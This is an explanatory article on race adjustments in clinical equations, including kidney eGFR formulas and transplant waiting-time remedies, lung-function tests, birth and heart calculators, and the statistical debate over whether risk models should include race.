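Some clinical equations treat racial groups differently by design, unlike pulse oximeters and skin-image collections, which disadvantage Black patients by accident. These equations include a race adjustment, a term that changes the result according to the patient's recorded race, so two people with the same age, sex and test results can get different answers.

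Vyas, Eisenstein and Jones (2020), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, listed 13 race-adjusted algorithms from across medicine and warned that many could direct attention and resources towards White patients. Researchers developed most of the adjustments in the same way. They collected data on patients and outcomes, ran a regression to see which characteristics were associated with the outcome, found that race was one, and added it to the equation. Vyas and colleagues call this logic defensible, but object that developers often didn't ask why race and the outcome were linked.

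| Tool | What it estimates | What the race term does |
|---|---|---|
| Get With The Guidelines heart failure score | Risk of dying in hospital | Adds 3 points if the patient is not Black |
| Society of Thoracic Surgeons calculator | Risks of heart surgery | Raises a low-risk patient's chance of dying in a bypass operation from 0.492% to 0.586% if the patient is Black |
| Kidney Donor Risk Index | Risk that a donated kidney will fail | Raises the risk if the donor is Black, by more than for diabetes or high blood pressure |
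| STONE score | Chance that pain in the side comes from a kidney stone | Adds 3 of a possible 13 points if the patient is not Black |
| FRAX, US version | Risk of a major fracture within 10 years | Multiplies a woman's risk by 0.43 if she is Black, 0.50 if Asian and 0.53 if Hispanic |

The evidence behind these terms varies. When other researchers tested the STONE score on new patients, race did not predict kidney stones. The donor index has stronger support, because kidneys from Black donors fail more often, but its developers did not explain why. Some specialists have proposed replacing race in the index with a test for variants of a gene called APOL1.

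### How a kidney result of 18 became 20.9

The glomerular filtration rate (GFR) is the amount of fluid the kidneys filter each minute, in millilitres, scaled to a standard body size. Measuring it directly requires injecting a tracer and tracking how fast the body clears it. Laboratories usually estimate GFR from creatinine, a waste product of muscle that builds up in the blood when the kidneys are failing. A lower estimated GFR (eGFR) indicates worse kidney function.

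An equation from 1999, known as MDRD, multiplied the eGFR of Black patients by 1.210. A research group called the Chronic Kidney Disease Epidemiology Collaboration (CKD-EPI) published a successor in 2009 with a multiplier of 1.159. For a man with more than 0.9 mg of creatinine per decilitre of blood, the 2009 equation is

eGFR = 141 × (creatinine ÷ 0.9)^−1.209 × 0.9929^age × 1.159 if Black

A 55-year-old man with a creatinine level of 3.57 has an eGFR of 18.0 without the multiplier. If his records list him as Black, the multiplier raises it to 20.9 (18.0 × 1.159). In the United States, a patient who is not yet on dialysis starts to build up waiting time for a kidney transplant when eGFR falls to 20 or below. The multiplier could therefore stop a Black man from building up waiting time when a White man of the same age with the same test result could do so.

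The Black man would have to wait until his unadjusted result fell to about 17.3 (20 ÷ 1.159). If his kidney function were declining by two points a year, he would start accruing waiting time for a transplant about 16 months later than a White man with the same test results.

The developers added the multiplier because, in their data, Black participants had more creatinine in their blood, on average, than other participants with the same measured GFR. Without the multiplier, the equation would have made Black participants' kidneys look worse than they were; with it, the average error was removed in both groups. The usual explanation for the higher creatinine was that Black Americans have more muscle. *Clinical Algorithms and the Legacy of Race-Based Correction*, a 2025 review, calls this a "biological conjecture", and Vyas and colleagues cite research that casts doubt on it.

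Critics also objected that the equation had only two categories, Black and everyone else, and that doctors had no guideline on which to use for someone with a White mother and a Black father. They worried most that a higher eGFR could delay a diagnosis, a referral to a specialist or a place on the transplant list for Black Americans, who are more than three times as likely as White Americans to suffer kidney failure. Defenders of the multiplier replied that dropping it could lead doctors to diagnose and treat kidney disease in Black patients who didn't have it.

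### The 2021 equation and its errors

In July 2020 the National Kidney Foundation and the American Society of Nephrology set up a task force on the use of race in estimating kidney function. It spent ten months comparing alternatives on six criteria, including accuracy, the consequences for care and how easily laboratories could adopt them, according to *Kidney Function Assessment in African American Patients*, a review for pharmacists. The task force recommended that every US laboratory immediately adopt a new CKD-EPI equation that omits race.

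The new equation isn't the old one with the multiplier deleted. Its developers fitted the whole formula again without telling it anyone's race, which changed the other numbers too. For the same man, it becomes

eGFR = 142 × (creatinine ÷ 0.9)^−1.200 × 0.9938^age

This gives 19.3 whatever his race. The developers also compared the equations with directly measured GFR in 4,050 people, of whom 579 were Black.

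| Equation | Result for the man above, if Black | Result if not Black | Typical error, Black participants | Typical error, other participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009, with multiplier | 20.9 | 18.0 | 3.7 too high | 0.5 too high |
| 2009, multiplier deleted | 18.0 | 18.0 | 7.1 too low | 0.5 too high |
| 2021 | 19.3 | 19.3 | 3.6 too low | 3.9 too high |

The 2021 equation is about as far off for Black patients as the 2009 equation was, but in the opposite direction, and it is less accurate for everyone else. The difference between the groups' errors more than doubled, from 3.2 points to 7.6, so the new equation is less well calibrated by race. If a Black and a White patient have the same 2021 result, the Black patient's kidneys are probably working better.

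Overestimating kidney function can delay treatment, while underestimating it can lead to unnecessary tests and restrictions on medicines. The task force's choice is reasonable if delay is the greater danger for a group with so much kidney failure. These typical errors are also small compared with the errors for individual patients. Under every equation, at least one in ten people had an estimate more than 30% away from the measured value.

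The test provides little evidence about patients close to needing a transplant. The 579 Black participants had an average measured GFR of 84, and only 14 of them had one below 30. The errors in the table may not apply to someone with a result of 19.

Results vary across other studies. *Bias and Accuracy of Glomerular Filtration Rate Estimating Equations in the US* (Yan, Williams and colleagues, 2024) combined 12 studies covering 44,721 people. Errors for Black participants from creatinine-based equations ranged from 9.0 points too high to 12.3 too low. *Test accuracy of glomerular filtration rate estimation with creatinine and cystatin C*, a 2026 study of English patients with moderate kidney disease, found that the 2021 creatinine equation was less accurate for Black patients than for White ones. But removing the race multiplier from the older equation did not significantly reduce its accuracy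 for Black patients, which suggests that the American multiplier doesn't suit Black people everywhere.

A different blood test, for the protein cystatin C, avoids most of the problem. The kidneys also filter cystatin C, and its level in the blood depends much less on race. Yan and colleagues found that equations using cystatin C alone were off by an average of only 0.5 points for Black participants and 0.1 for others. The English study found no evidence that equations containing cystatin C were less accurate for any ethnic group. However, laboratories have long measured creatinine routinely and cystatin C much less often.

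According to *CYSTATIN C*, a review of kidney monitoring in diabetes, Europe's federation of clinical laboratories still supports the 2009 equation, but without a separate result for Black patients. This keeps the more accurate equation for the majority but gives Black patients the version whose results were 7.1 points too low in the American test, though the federation also recommends more use of cystatin C.

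A new equation also doesn't guarantee different care. Stanford researchers studied more than 547,000 patients before and after their health system adopted the 2021 equation in December 2021. Stanford Health Policy's *Removing Race Adjustment in Chronic Kidney Disease Care* reports that they found no change in referrals or visits to kidney specialists, for Black patients or anyone else. The researchers pointed out that doctors don't rely on eGFR alone, and that income, insurance and access to care also limit who sees a specialist.

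### Giving back lost waiting time

Transplant lists are different because patients qualify at a fixed cutoff. The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which runs the US transplant system, banned race-adjusted eGFR on 27 July 2022. The ban had little visible effect at first. HRSA's *Six-month monitoring report for OPTN race-neutral eGFR calculations requirement now available* lists 6,605 Black patients added to the kidney list in the period before the ban and 6,629 in the six months after it. The number of transplants didn't change much either.

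The ban also did not restore the waiting time that Black patients had already lost, so on 5 January 2023 the OPTN ordered every kidney transplant programme to search its waiting list for these patients within a year. According to a presentation by SRTR, the national registry of transplant results, a Black candidate qualifies if an old test gave an eGFR above 20 with the race adjustment but would have given 20 or below without it. The programme then backdates the candidate's waiting time to the date of that test. The man with a creatinine level of 3.57 would qualify, because his eGFR of 20.9 falls to 19.3 or 18.0 without the adjustment, depending on which race-free equation the programme uses.

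Khazanchi and colleagues studied what happened next, using records of 181,314 kidney candidates, 31.1% of them Black. By June 2025, 21,119 people had received extra waiting time, according to HealthDay (2026). The median gain was 1.7 years. The gains totaled 51,061 years, an average of 2.4 years per person, so some people must have gained far more than the median. Waits for a kidney average three to five years.

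The transplant rate for Black candidates rose by 5.3 per 1,000 listings when the policy began. It then fell by 0.10 per 1,000 each month, but the rate for other candidates fell at the same pace, so the decline doesn't show that the policy's effect was fading. *An effort to remedy harm from a race-based kidney test* (2026), an Associated Press story in The Philadelphia Inquirer, reports that 7,484 of the people who gained time received a kidney during the study. Many of them would have received one without the policy, so the policy did not cause all of these transplants.

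Donated kidneys are scarce, so moving one patient up the list can move another down. If every extra transplant for a Black candidate had meant one fewer for other candidates, their transplant rate would have fallen by roughly 2.4 per 1,000 listings. Khazanchi and colleagues estimated a rise of 0.6, which was not statistically significant. This result is encouraging but doesn't rule out a small loss. Total transplants grew during the study, which may have hidden competition between patients.

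The policy has missed many people. *A Race-Inclusive Policy Kept Many Black Patients Off the Kidney Transplant Waiting* (Glasgow, 2026) describes separate research by Jesse Schold, who found that 32% of Black candidates' listings received extra time and that the share varied between transplant centres. Some patients never had a qualifying test result, for example because nobody discovered their kidney disease until their kidneys failed. Others had one but couldn't prove it. *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* reports that of the 274 Black patients eligible for review at one hospital, 109 received extra time and 104 lacked the necessary laboratory records. People who could afford regular care are more likely to have old blood tests on file, so the policy probably works least well for those with the worst access to doctors.

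The remedy also depends on recording race, because only candidates registered as Black or African American can receive the extra time. A hospital that leaves race out of its equation therefore still needs to know patients' race to repair the harm the old equation did. *Monitor Ongoing eGFR Modification Policy Requirements* (Poff, 2025) describes a proposal that transplant programmes adopt written procedures for confirming each candidate's race, searching for old results and telling candidates the outcome.

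### Lung function

In spirometry, a common lung function test, a patient takes a deep breath and blows as hard as possible into a machine that measures the volume and speed of the air. The doctor compares the result with the value expected for a healthy person of the same age, sex and height. For decades, American machines also adjusted for race, lowering the expected value by 10% to 15% for Black patients and by 4% to 6% for Asian patients.

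The idea that Black people have weaker lungs is much older than the equations. The NYC Health Department's *NYC Coalition to End Racism in Clinical Algorithms (CERCA) Program Evaluation* (2025) traces it to a remark Thomas Jefferson made in 1785 about enslaved people. Samuel Cartwright, a doctor and plantation owner, later used a spirometer to argue that Black people benefited from forced labour. The modern adjustment came from a 1999 study of a national health survey, which found average differences in lung capacity between racial groups. The survey couldn't show whether the differences came from inherited body shape or from poor nutrition, pollution and other living conditions.

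Suppose the expected volume is 4.0 litres for a White man and 3.5 litres for a Black man of the same age and height, and a clinic counts anything below 80% of the expected value as impaired. A Black man who blows 2.9 litres gets 83% and is counted as normal, while a White man who blows 3.1 litres gets 78% and is counted as impaired, although he blew more air. If the clinic switches to a single expected value of 3.75 litres, the Black man gets 77% and the White man 83%, so the Black man is now counted as impaired and the White man as normal. Real clinics use more complicated cut-offs, but a race-neutral standard has this effect because it falls between the old values for the two groups.

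The Global Lung Function Initiative, an international group of specialists, published race-neutral lung-function equations in 2022, and the American Thoracic Society recommended them in March 2023. *Implications of Race Adjustment in Lung-Function Equations* (Diao, He and colleagues, 2024) compared them with the initiative's race-specific 2012 equations, using data on 369,077 people. HealthDay (2024) reported that the two sets predicted later breathing problems about equally well. Accuracy is therefore not enough to decide which set to use, but the choice makes a great difference to people near a cut-off.

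Diao and colleagues estimated how many of the 249 million Americans aged 6 to 79 who can take the test would get a different result.

| Classification that could change | People affected |
|---|---|
| Whether they have a lung impairment, or which type | 12.5 million |
| Medical impairment rating | 8.16 million |
| Eligibility for certain jobs | 2.28 million |
| Severity grade of chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) | 2.05 million |
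| Military disability compensation | 413,000 |

Some people are counted in several rows, and each row includes people who move in both directions. The clearest racial pattern is in non-obstructive impairment, in which the lungs hold less air than expected. A summary by epocrates, a medical reference service, gives a rise of 141% among Black people and a fall of 69% among White people. An earlier study cited by the NYC Health Department put the rise among Black people at 40%, so the size of the effect depends heavily on whom researchers test and which equations they compare.

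The pattern is different for obstructive diseases such as asthma and COPD. Doctors diagnose them from the share of a breath that a patient can blow out in the first second, not from lung size, so a lower expected volume doesn't automatically make White patients look healthier. Managed Healthcare Executive reports that the new equations would classify another 2.1 million White people, 349,000 Hispanic people and 110,000 Black people as having obstructive disease. According to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *How to cover the new race-free lung function calculator*, about 565,000 people would lose that classification, most of them Asian or outside the standard racial categories.

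A worse lung test result can help or hurt a patient, depending on how it is used. It can lead to treatment for a disease that doctors had missed, and it can raise disability pay. Diao and colleagues estimated that payments would rise by more than $1 billion a year for Black veterans and fall by $0.5 billion for White veterans. But a worse result could also disqualify a Black applicant from becoming a firefighter. Surgeons use lung tests to judge who can safely have an operation, so it could count against a patient who needs one. For someone with lung cancer, losing the chance of surgery could be far worse than a missed diagnosis of mild lung disease.

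These projections assume that everyone uses the new equations with the existing cut-offs. An employer or a surgeon could also change the cut-off or rely less on it. A fire service, for example, can directly test whether an applicant can climb stairs in heavy equipment.

### Birth and heart calculators

Doctors have used the calculator for vaginal birth after caesarean (VBAC) to advise pregnant women who have had a caesarean and are deciding whether to attempt labour. The original 2007 version lowered the predicted chance of success for Black and Hispanic women by subtracting 0.671 and 0.680, respectively, from the logarithm of the odds, which cuts the odds roughly in half. If a White woman's predicted chance was 70%, an otherwise identical Black woman's would be 54%. Vyas and colleagues ask what a doctor should do for a Black woman from the Dominican Republic who is also Hispanic. Applying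 both adjustments would lower a 70% prediction to 38%.

The study behind the calculator had also linked success to marital status and type of insurance, but the developers left those out, so they had not chosen the equation's variables on statistical grounds alone. In 2021 the research network responsible for the calculator replaced race and ethnicity with a question about chronic high blood pressure, and the American College of Obstetricians and Gynecologists endorsed the change.

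Replacing the old calculator may have little effect on births. New York hospitals that set out to replace it found that their staff barely used it, according to the Digital Medicine Society. They also found that race often influenced the advice women received anyway, and a new equation can't correct that. In a survey, however, about one in five nurse-midwives said that people had used the old calculator to discourage or prevent women from attempting a vaginal birth.

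Race adjustment in heart calculators can lower or raise Black patients' estimated risk. The heart failure score gives them a lower risk of death, which could reduce the care they receive. KFF's *Use of Race in Clinical Diagnosis and Decision Making*, an earlier table of race-based tools, notes that the widely used calculator for the 10-year risk of heart attack and stroke gave Black patients a higher risk than others with the same risk factors, which could lead doctors to prescribe them more statins. Removing race from that calculator could mean less preventive treatment for Black patients, which would benefit them only if the old estimates were too high.

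The race term in the heart surgery equation raises the estimated death rate for a low-risk bypass patient by about one death per 1,000 operations. Vyas and colleagues fear that this could steer Black patients away from surgery. Such a small difference seems unlikely to change the decision for a healthy patient, but a similar percentage increase would matter more for someone already at high risk.

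### The case for removal, premise by premise

Vyas and colleagues don't want doctors to ignore race, and they support recording it to study inequality. They object to using it to decide what care an individual gets. Together with the campaigns that followed, their case comes to this:

1. Race is a social category and a poor guide to a patient's genes.
2. An equation should adjust for race only if strong evidence supports the difference and there is a plausible cause that justifies the adjustment.
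3. Most existing adjustments fail that test, and many of them direct care away from patients who already get too little.
4. Removing them will make care fairer, and the benefits will outweigh any new errors.

The first premise, that race is a social category, has good support. Genetic studies find more variation within racial groups than between them. But a social category can still carry useful information about a patient's living conditions and medical care, and the general case for keeping race as a predictor starts from this point.

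The second premise is the most disputed. Doctors use many predictors that nobody fully understands, and the Society of Thoracic Surgeons kept race in its calculator while admitting that it did not know the mechanism. Vyas and colleagues answer that race needs a higher standard because an adjustment can make the results of racism look like a biological difference. If Black women have fewer successful vaginal births because hospitals treat them worse, a calculator that predicts failure gives hospitals a reason to keep treating them that way. This is a good argument against using the prediction to discourage women from attempting vaginal birth. It is less convincing against an adjustment that corrects a laboratory test meant to measure how well a patient's kidneys work now, whatever the cause.

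The third premise is true of some tools and not others. The race adjustment in the STONE score lacks adequate evidence. The kidney multiplier reflected a real difference in the American data, but nobody had established why the difference existed, and the multiplier's errors tended to delay care. The adjustment in the heart attack and stroke risk calculator directed more treatment to Black patients. Vyas and colleagues themselves recommend judging each tool separately, by asking whether the evidence supports the adjustment, what causes the racial difference, and how the adjustment affects inequality.

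In cases of doubt, they favour practices that may reduce inequality over those that may increase it. This makes sense for transplant waiting time, where a later start clearly disadvantages the patient. It gives less guidance when the same lung test result can bring one Black patient a pension and deprive another of a job.

Whether the fourth premise holds depends on what replaces the old equation. Deleting the kidney multiplier produced the largest error for Black patients, refitting the equation spread the error between groups, and adding cystatin C largely avoided the error. The most promising replacements, such as cystatin C for creatinine or a genetic test for donated kidneys, measure something closer to the cause than race is.

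### What removal can cost

A new kidney equation could harm patients most often by changing their drug doses. The kidneys clear many medicines from the body, so doctors reduce the dose or avoid the drug when eGFR is low. For a 55-year-old man with moderately reduced kidney function, switching from the 2009 to the 2021 equation lowers eGFR by about 8% if he is Black and raises it by about 7% if he is not. If a drug is unsafe below an eGFR of 30, a Black man whose eGFR fell from 32 to 29.5 would no longer qualify for it, while a White man whose eGFR rose from 29 to 31 would become eligible. If the 2021 equation's average errors hold near that cutoff, some Black patients will get too little medicine and some White patients too much.

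Pharmacists have nevertheless moved towards the new equation. On 1 June 2026 the National Kidney Foundation (2026) and several US pharmacy organisations called for a nationwide switch to it for decisions about medicines. Their guidance is as much about retiring an outdated formula as about removing race. The old formula, Cockcroft-Gault, has no race term. Its developers based it on 249 White men nearly 50 years ago, and laboratories have since changed how they measure creatinine.

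The guidance also requires an adjustment for body size. Laboratories report eGFR for a standard body surface of 1.73 square metres, but a larger person clears more of a drug. The dose should therefore depend on

eGFR × body surface area ÷ 1.73

For a man with an eGFR of 50 and a surface area of 2.1 square metres, this gives 61. Skipping this step could cause a larger error than the choice between the 2009 and 2021 equations. The National Kidney Foundation argues that the new method predicts drug clearance more accurately, but its announcement includes no figures on how many doses would change or how patients would be affected. Cancer is a particular concern because many chemotherapy drugs have a narrow range of safe doses. *GFR Evaluation Among Patients with Cancer*, a 2026 review, notes that the studies behind the equations typically did not include people with cancer.

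Unlike patients waiting for a transplant, potential living donors have to show that their kidneys are healthy enough to donate one, so a hospital could turn down a Black donor if an equation underestimates their kidney function. In a study of potential donors in California that Yan and colleagues included, the 2009 equation without its multiplier underestimated Black candidates' kidney function by an average of 12.3 points. The study had only 37 Black candidates, and the true average error could plausibly be anywhere from 4.5 to 20.1 points. Fewer Black donors could mean fewer transplants for Black patients, who often receive kidneys from relatives.

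Hospitals can avoid this by measuring a potential donor's GFR directly, as the California hospital did, or by adding cystatin C to the estimate. HCPLive (2026) reports that Khazanchi and colleagues found no significant change in transplants from living donors, for Black candidates or others. That is mildly reassuring, but they studied the waiting-time policy and did not count the donors whom hospitals rejected because of a new equation.

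The NYC Health Department cited a national estimate that removing the kidney adjustment could give 3.3 million more Black Americans a diagnosis of stage 3 kidney disease, qualify 300,000 more for referral to a specialist, and make 31,000 more eligible for transplant evaluation. The 2021 equation should reclassify fewer people, because it gives Black patients higher results than the old equation does without its multiplier. Some of the people newly diagnosed would get treatment in time to protect their kidneys, but others would have healthy kidneys and face worry, extra appointments and restrictions on their medicines without any benefit.

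So far the evidence of benefit is stronger than the evidence of harm, mainly because the transplant policy's effects have been measured in numbers of recipients and years of waiting time, whereas most of the harms are projected from equations. Those harms could still be real, since few studies have followed the patients whose doses, jobs or operations changed. The Stanford result suggests that projections can overstate both benefits and harms.

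### An uneven changeover

The move away from race-based tools, which KFF reviewed in November 2026, has been faster in some places than others. Twelve health systems around Philadelphia have dropped race from their kidney and lung equations, the VBAC calculator and guidelines on anaemia in pregnancy. AONL's *Health systems remove race from clinical algorithms* reports that 721 of their patients moved onto or up the kidney transplant list as a result, and 63 of them received a kidney in 2023. Five years after the task force's recommendation, *From Equation to Equity* (McGovern, October 2026) still described hospitals' adoption of the new kidney equation as uneven.

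Lung equations have changed more slowly. In New York's coalition of hospitals, five of the eight institutions working on lung tests were still planning the switch to race-neutral equations in 2024. One regional network of veterans' hospitals approved the switch unanimously in March 2023, and *The Time for Race-Neutral Pulmonary Function Norms is Now* reports that six of the network's eight facilities had made it. Diao has attributed part of the delay to "inertia", since doctors build habits around the old numbers and many machines still contain the old equations. While hospitals use different equations, a Black patient who moves from one to another may get a different lung diagnosis even though their lungs haven't changed.

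## The case for including race in risk models, and the replies

While hospitals remove race from their equations, some economists and statisticians argue that many risk models should keep it. They accept that race is a social category. Their argument has four steps:

1. Racial groups differ in average risk for reasons that a model's other inputs don't capture.
2. A race-blind model therefore underestimates risk in some groups and overestimates it in others.
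3. Doctors who rely on these estimates treat some patients too little and others too much.
4. Leaving race out can therefore harm patients, including the ones it was meant to protect.

*Designing Equitable Algorithms* (2023) compares models that estimate a person's risk of diabetes from age and body mass index, with and without race. The model without race underestimates risk for Asian patients and overestimates it for White patients. If doctors use that model to offer a blood test to everyone with an estimated risk above 1.5%, they will miss some Asian patients who need the test and offer it to some White patients who don't.

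### Why more information should improve decisions

The economist Charles Manski (2021), in *Patient-centered appraisal of race-free clinical risk assessment*, gives the argument a mathematical form. Let x stand for the inputs a model already uses, z for race, and P(x, z) for the chance of illness among patients who share both. Suppose that treating a patient with risk r is worth r − t, where t is the threshold at which the benefits equal the costs. Then, among patients with the same x,

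average of max[P(x, z) − t, 0] ≥ max[P(x) − t, 0]

The left side is what patients gain when doctors know their race, and the right side is what they gain when doctors don't.

For example, suppose a statin is worth taking above a 7.5% risk of heart disease. Among 60-year-olds with a certain cholesterol level, the risk is 5% in one racial group and 11% in another of equal size. A race-blind model gives them all 8%, so everyone gets the drug, and the lower-risk group would be better off without it. Among 50-year-olds the risks are 3% and 9%. The model gives them all 6%, so nobody gets the drug, and the higher-risk group misses a treatment it would benefit from. A race-aware model avoids both mistakes. This is why Manski concludes that race-free risk assessment "would harm patients of all races".

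Manski, Mullahy and Venkataramani (2022), in *Using Measures of Race to Make Clinical Predictions*, extended the argument to a society where racism makes some groups sicker before they see a doctor. They concluded that prevention is the best way to reduce those inequalities, and that a doctor treating a patient should still use every available predictor.

The mathematics is right, but the result depends on three conditions. Doctors must act in each patient's interest. One patient's treatment must not affect another's, so the result doesn't apply to allocating donated kidneys. And the model must use the true risk for each group, whereas real models use estimates, sometimes based on a few hundred patients.

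### Two tests with bowel cancer

In *Racial and Ethnic Bias in Risk Prediction Models for Colorectal Cancer Recurrence* (2023), Khor, Haupt and colleagues tested the argument on 4,230 patients in southern California who had surgery for bowel cancer between 2008 and 2013. The cancer returned within three years in 13.8% of Black patients, 13.0% of Hispanic patients, 12.5% of Asian and Pacific Islander patients and 9.5% of White patients. A model that predicts recurrence could help doctors decide whom to monitor closely.

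The researchers built four models. The first left race out, the second included race and let its effect vary with cancer stage, the third let race alter the effect of every input, and the fourth used a separate model for each group. The table compares the race-blind model with the simplest race-aware one at a 5% risk threshold.

| Result | White | Black | Hispanic | Asian and Pacific Islander |
|---|---|---|---|---|
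| False negative rate, race-blind | 3.1% | 8.3% | 12.0% | 10.0% |
| False negative rate, race-aware | 7.9% | 7.0% | 9.2% | 1.6% |
| False positive rate, race-blind | 69.1% | 65.0% | 70.0% | 64.4% |
| False positive rate, race-aware | 64.1% | 74.9% | 75.7% | 81.9% |
| Net benefit, race-blind | 62.7% | 72.5% | 65.2% | 65.7% |
| Net benefit, race-aware | 60.4% | 70.9% | 66.2% | 67.5% |

Including race made the false negative rates more equal. It also improved calibration for Black patients. The race-blind model had overestimated their risk when it was low and underestimated it when it was high. Khor and colleagues concluded that simply leaving race out could lead to worse care for minority patients.

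Khor and colleagues' net benefit figures are less favourable to the race-aware model. Net benefit combines false negatives and false positives into one score, given here as a percentage of the best possible result. At this threshold, catching one recurrence offsets 19 false alarms. By this measure the race-aware model was better for Hispanic and Asian patients but worse for White and Black patients, and slightly worse overall (64.6% against 65.4%). For Black patients, the drop in the false negative rate amounts to about one fewer missed recurrence, while the false positive rate rose by ten percentage points. The differences in net benefit are small and the study gives no confidence intervals for them, so it doesn't establish that either model is better for Black patients.

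The two more complex models ranked patients less accurately in every group, probably because the groups were too small for so many extra terms. For Hispanic patients, monitoring everyone had a higher net benefit (67.5%) than using any of the four models.

Including race can also help a model weight its other inputs by how reliable they are for each group. In *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities*, Zink, Obermeyer (who also led the 2019 study of Impact Pro) and Pierson (2024) studied family history of bowel cancer in 77,836 adults from the southeastern United States. Black participants were less likely than White participants to report a relative with bowel cancer, 5.9% against 8.4%, and more likely to say they didn't know. Yet a slightly higher share of Black participants developed the disease within ten years, 1.5% against 1.3%.

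Zink and colleagues compared a race-blind model with one whose race terms were

log odds of cancer = … + b·F + c·B + d·F·B

where F is 1 for people who report a family history and B is 1 for Black participants. In the race-blind model, a reported family history raised everyone's odds of cancer by 26%. In the race-aware model, it raised them by 80% for White participants and only 2% for Black participants. Black participants who reported no family history had 38% higher odds than similar White participants, which suggests that "no family history" on a Black patient's form is less reassuring.

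Including race raised the Black share of people in the top half of predicted risk from 66.1% to 74.4%. Black participants made up 69.1% of the sample and, judging by the cancer rates, had about 72% of the cancers. The race-aware model was also better calibrated for both groups. However, AUC, which measures how well a model ranks patients, rose only from 0.606 to 0.613 overall and from 0.608 to 0.611 among Black participants. A term that raises every Black participant's score can't change their order within the group, so most of the improvement came from comparing Black and White participants more accurately.

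Unreported family history probably explains only part of the result. If half of the Black participants with an affected relative didn't report it, they would make up about 6% of those recorded as having no family history, too few to raise that group's average risk much. The apparent effect of family history would fall from 80% to about 71%, not to 2%. Mistaken reports of a relative's cancer, differences in screening or chance may account for the rest. Zink and colleagues found that the pattern remained after they adjusted for education, income and insurance, and they acknowledge that other effects may contribute. Whatever the cause, the race-blind model underestimated Black participants' risk.

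### Judging algorithms by their consequences

Accuracy matters because it affects what happens to patients. In their review of seven algorithms, Coots and colleagues argue that fairness should depend on those effects, not on whether an algorithm uses race or flags equal shares of each group. This is a consequentialist view, one that judges an action by its results. Applied to race in a risk model, it suggests five steps:

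1. Check that the label measures the outcome that matters.
2. Compare the race-blind and race-aware estimates with what actually happened to patients.
3. Count the patients whose treatment would change.
4. Estimate how much those patients would gain or lose, including the costs of tests and treatment.
5. Weigh the result against the costs of using race, such as stigma.

The review also distinguishes decisions that patients make with their doctors, such as whether to have a scan, from rationing scarce resources. Its conclusions differ by algorithm.

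| Algorithm | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Lung cancer risk model | Equal screening rates would require a threshold of about 2.6% for Black patients and 1.2% for Asian and Hispanic patients, in place of 2% for everyone. Some members of all three groups would be worse off. |
| Model of life-years gained from lung screening | It may favour groups that live longer for social reasons, so its label needs scrutiny. |
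| Calculator for vaginal birth after caesarean | Critics should stop comparing how often it recommends labour in each group. The developers of the race-blind version did not report its accuracy by race. |
| Heart attack and stroke calculators | The new race-blind equations add heart failure to the label and may lead to better decisions, but nobody can fully judge the effect of dropping race without estimating health gains. |
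| Heart failure score for hospital patients | Lower scores for Black patients may be correct where the score was developed, but too low in hospitals that serve poorer patients. |
| Kidney function equation | Cystatin C is better than creatinine without race. Policymakers who want more equal access to transplants should pursue that goal openly. |
| Cost-based care management score | Change the label. |

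According to the review, only the last algorithm is plainly biased, and its fault is unrelated to the use of race. Most of the review's verdicts are based on estimated risks rather than the health of patients treated under each version of an algorithm, so the review has less evidence about consequences than its name for the approach implies.

### A large error in risk, a small loss of health

Including race in risk models for diabetes screening had only a small benefit. Coots and colleagues trained two models, one with race and one without, on data from about 18,000 people in NHANES. The race-blind model was badly calibrated, but both models gave the same screening advice for 94% of people, and including race raised the total benefit of screening by only 0.2%. *Reevaluating the Role of Race and Ethnicity in Diabetes Screening* (2023) estimates the gain at about $7.77 per Asian person, $1.60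 per White person and almost nothing per Black or Hispanic person.

Coots, Saghafian and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Considering the Value of Race and Ethnicity*, found the same pattern in three other diseases. They averaged race out of established race-aware models to create race-blind versions. One unit of benefit in the table is the value of treating or screening one person who has or will develop the disease, before subtracting costs.

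| Decision | Risk threshold | Same advice with or without race | Benefit of the race-blind model, per 10,000 people | Extra benefit from including race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statins for heart disease | 7.5% | 98% | 388 | 2.0 |
| Drugs to prevent breast cancer | 1.67% | 97% | 11 | 0.49 |
| Scans for lung cancer | 2% | 95% | 158 | 1.76 |

Most people are far enough from the treatment threshold that a better risk estimate doesn't change their treatment, and those whose treatment does change gain little from the change. If a statin is worth taking above a 7.5% risk, it makes no difference whether someone at exactly 7.5% takes it, and treating 100 people with an 8% risk gains only half a unit of benefit.

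The largest gain for any racial group was 17 units per 10,000 people. Even a gain of 2.0 units per 10,000 would total 20,000 units among 100 million adults. Black patients gained most for heart disease, Asian patients for breast cancer and Hispanic patients for lung cancer. This supports the claim that race-blind models tend to be least accurate for minorities, because such models mostly reflect the largest group.

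Including race matters much more when treatment is scarce. Suppose there were only enough statins for people with a risk above 12%, about a quarter of the population. Leaving out 100 people with a 12.5% risk would then lose five units, ten times as much as in the earlier example. Coots and colleagues estimated that including race would bring Black patients about 80 extra units per 10,000, on top of 533 from the race-blind model. The gain would come from moving higher-risk Black patients ahead of lower-risk patients from other groups, so some people would lose access to statins.

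These estimates assume that the race-aware models give the true risks, so including race can't reduce the total benefit. When Khor and colleagues compared their models with actual recurrences, the race-aware model did slightly worse overall. The three case studies therefore show how much benefit an accurate race term could bring, but not that the terms in current models are accurate.

### Replies that dispute the statistics

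Some critics doubt that including race improves predictions enough, or for the right people. One reply is that race only stands in for causes such as poverty, pollution and poor access to care, which could be measured and used in the model instead. *Promoting Equity In Clinical Decision Making* (Hernandez-Boussard, Siddique and colleagues, 2023) recommends decision tools that take account of these social and environmental factors.

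UTICalc, a calculator for urinary infections in young children with a fever, shows that replacing race can work. Its developers replaced race with two questions, about earlier infections and how long the fever had lasted. The calculator recommends collecting urine through a catheter, an uncomfortable procedure, if the estimated risk of infection is 2% or more. At that cut-off, the revised version still identified about 96% of infections.

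In *A Decision-Theoretic Perspective on Fairness in Clinical Predictive Models* (2026), Anderson, Shaikh and colleagues compared the two versions. The new version made detection rates for Black children and other children more equal. It changed the advice on using a catheter for 34 of 112 Black children, mostly from no to yes, and for 43 of 180 others, mostly from yes to no. But the expected value of the children's outcomes fell only slightly, from 0.9504 to 0.9499. They calculated this value from the cost of care, so it may not reflect differences in discomfort or long-term health.

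Heart specialists took a similar approach with PREVENT, the new calculator for heart disease and stroke. It leaves out race and can use a measure of deprivation in the patient's zip code. Its developers report good calibration for Black patients. According to the review by Coots and colleagues, switching to PREVENT would make about 17 million fewer adults eligible for statins or blood pressure drugs, and would affect a larger share of Black adults than of White adults. But the older calculator overestimated risk in every group, so many of these people may not have needed the drugs.

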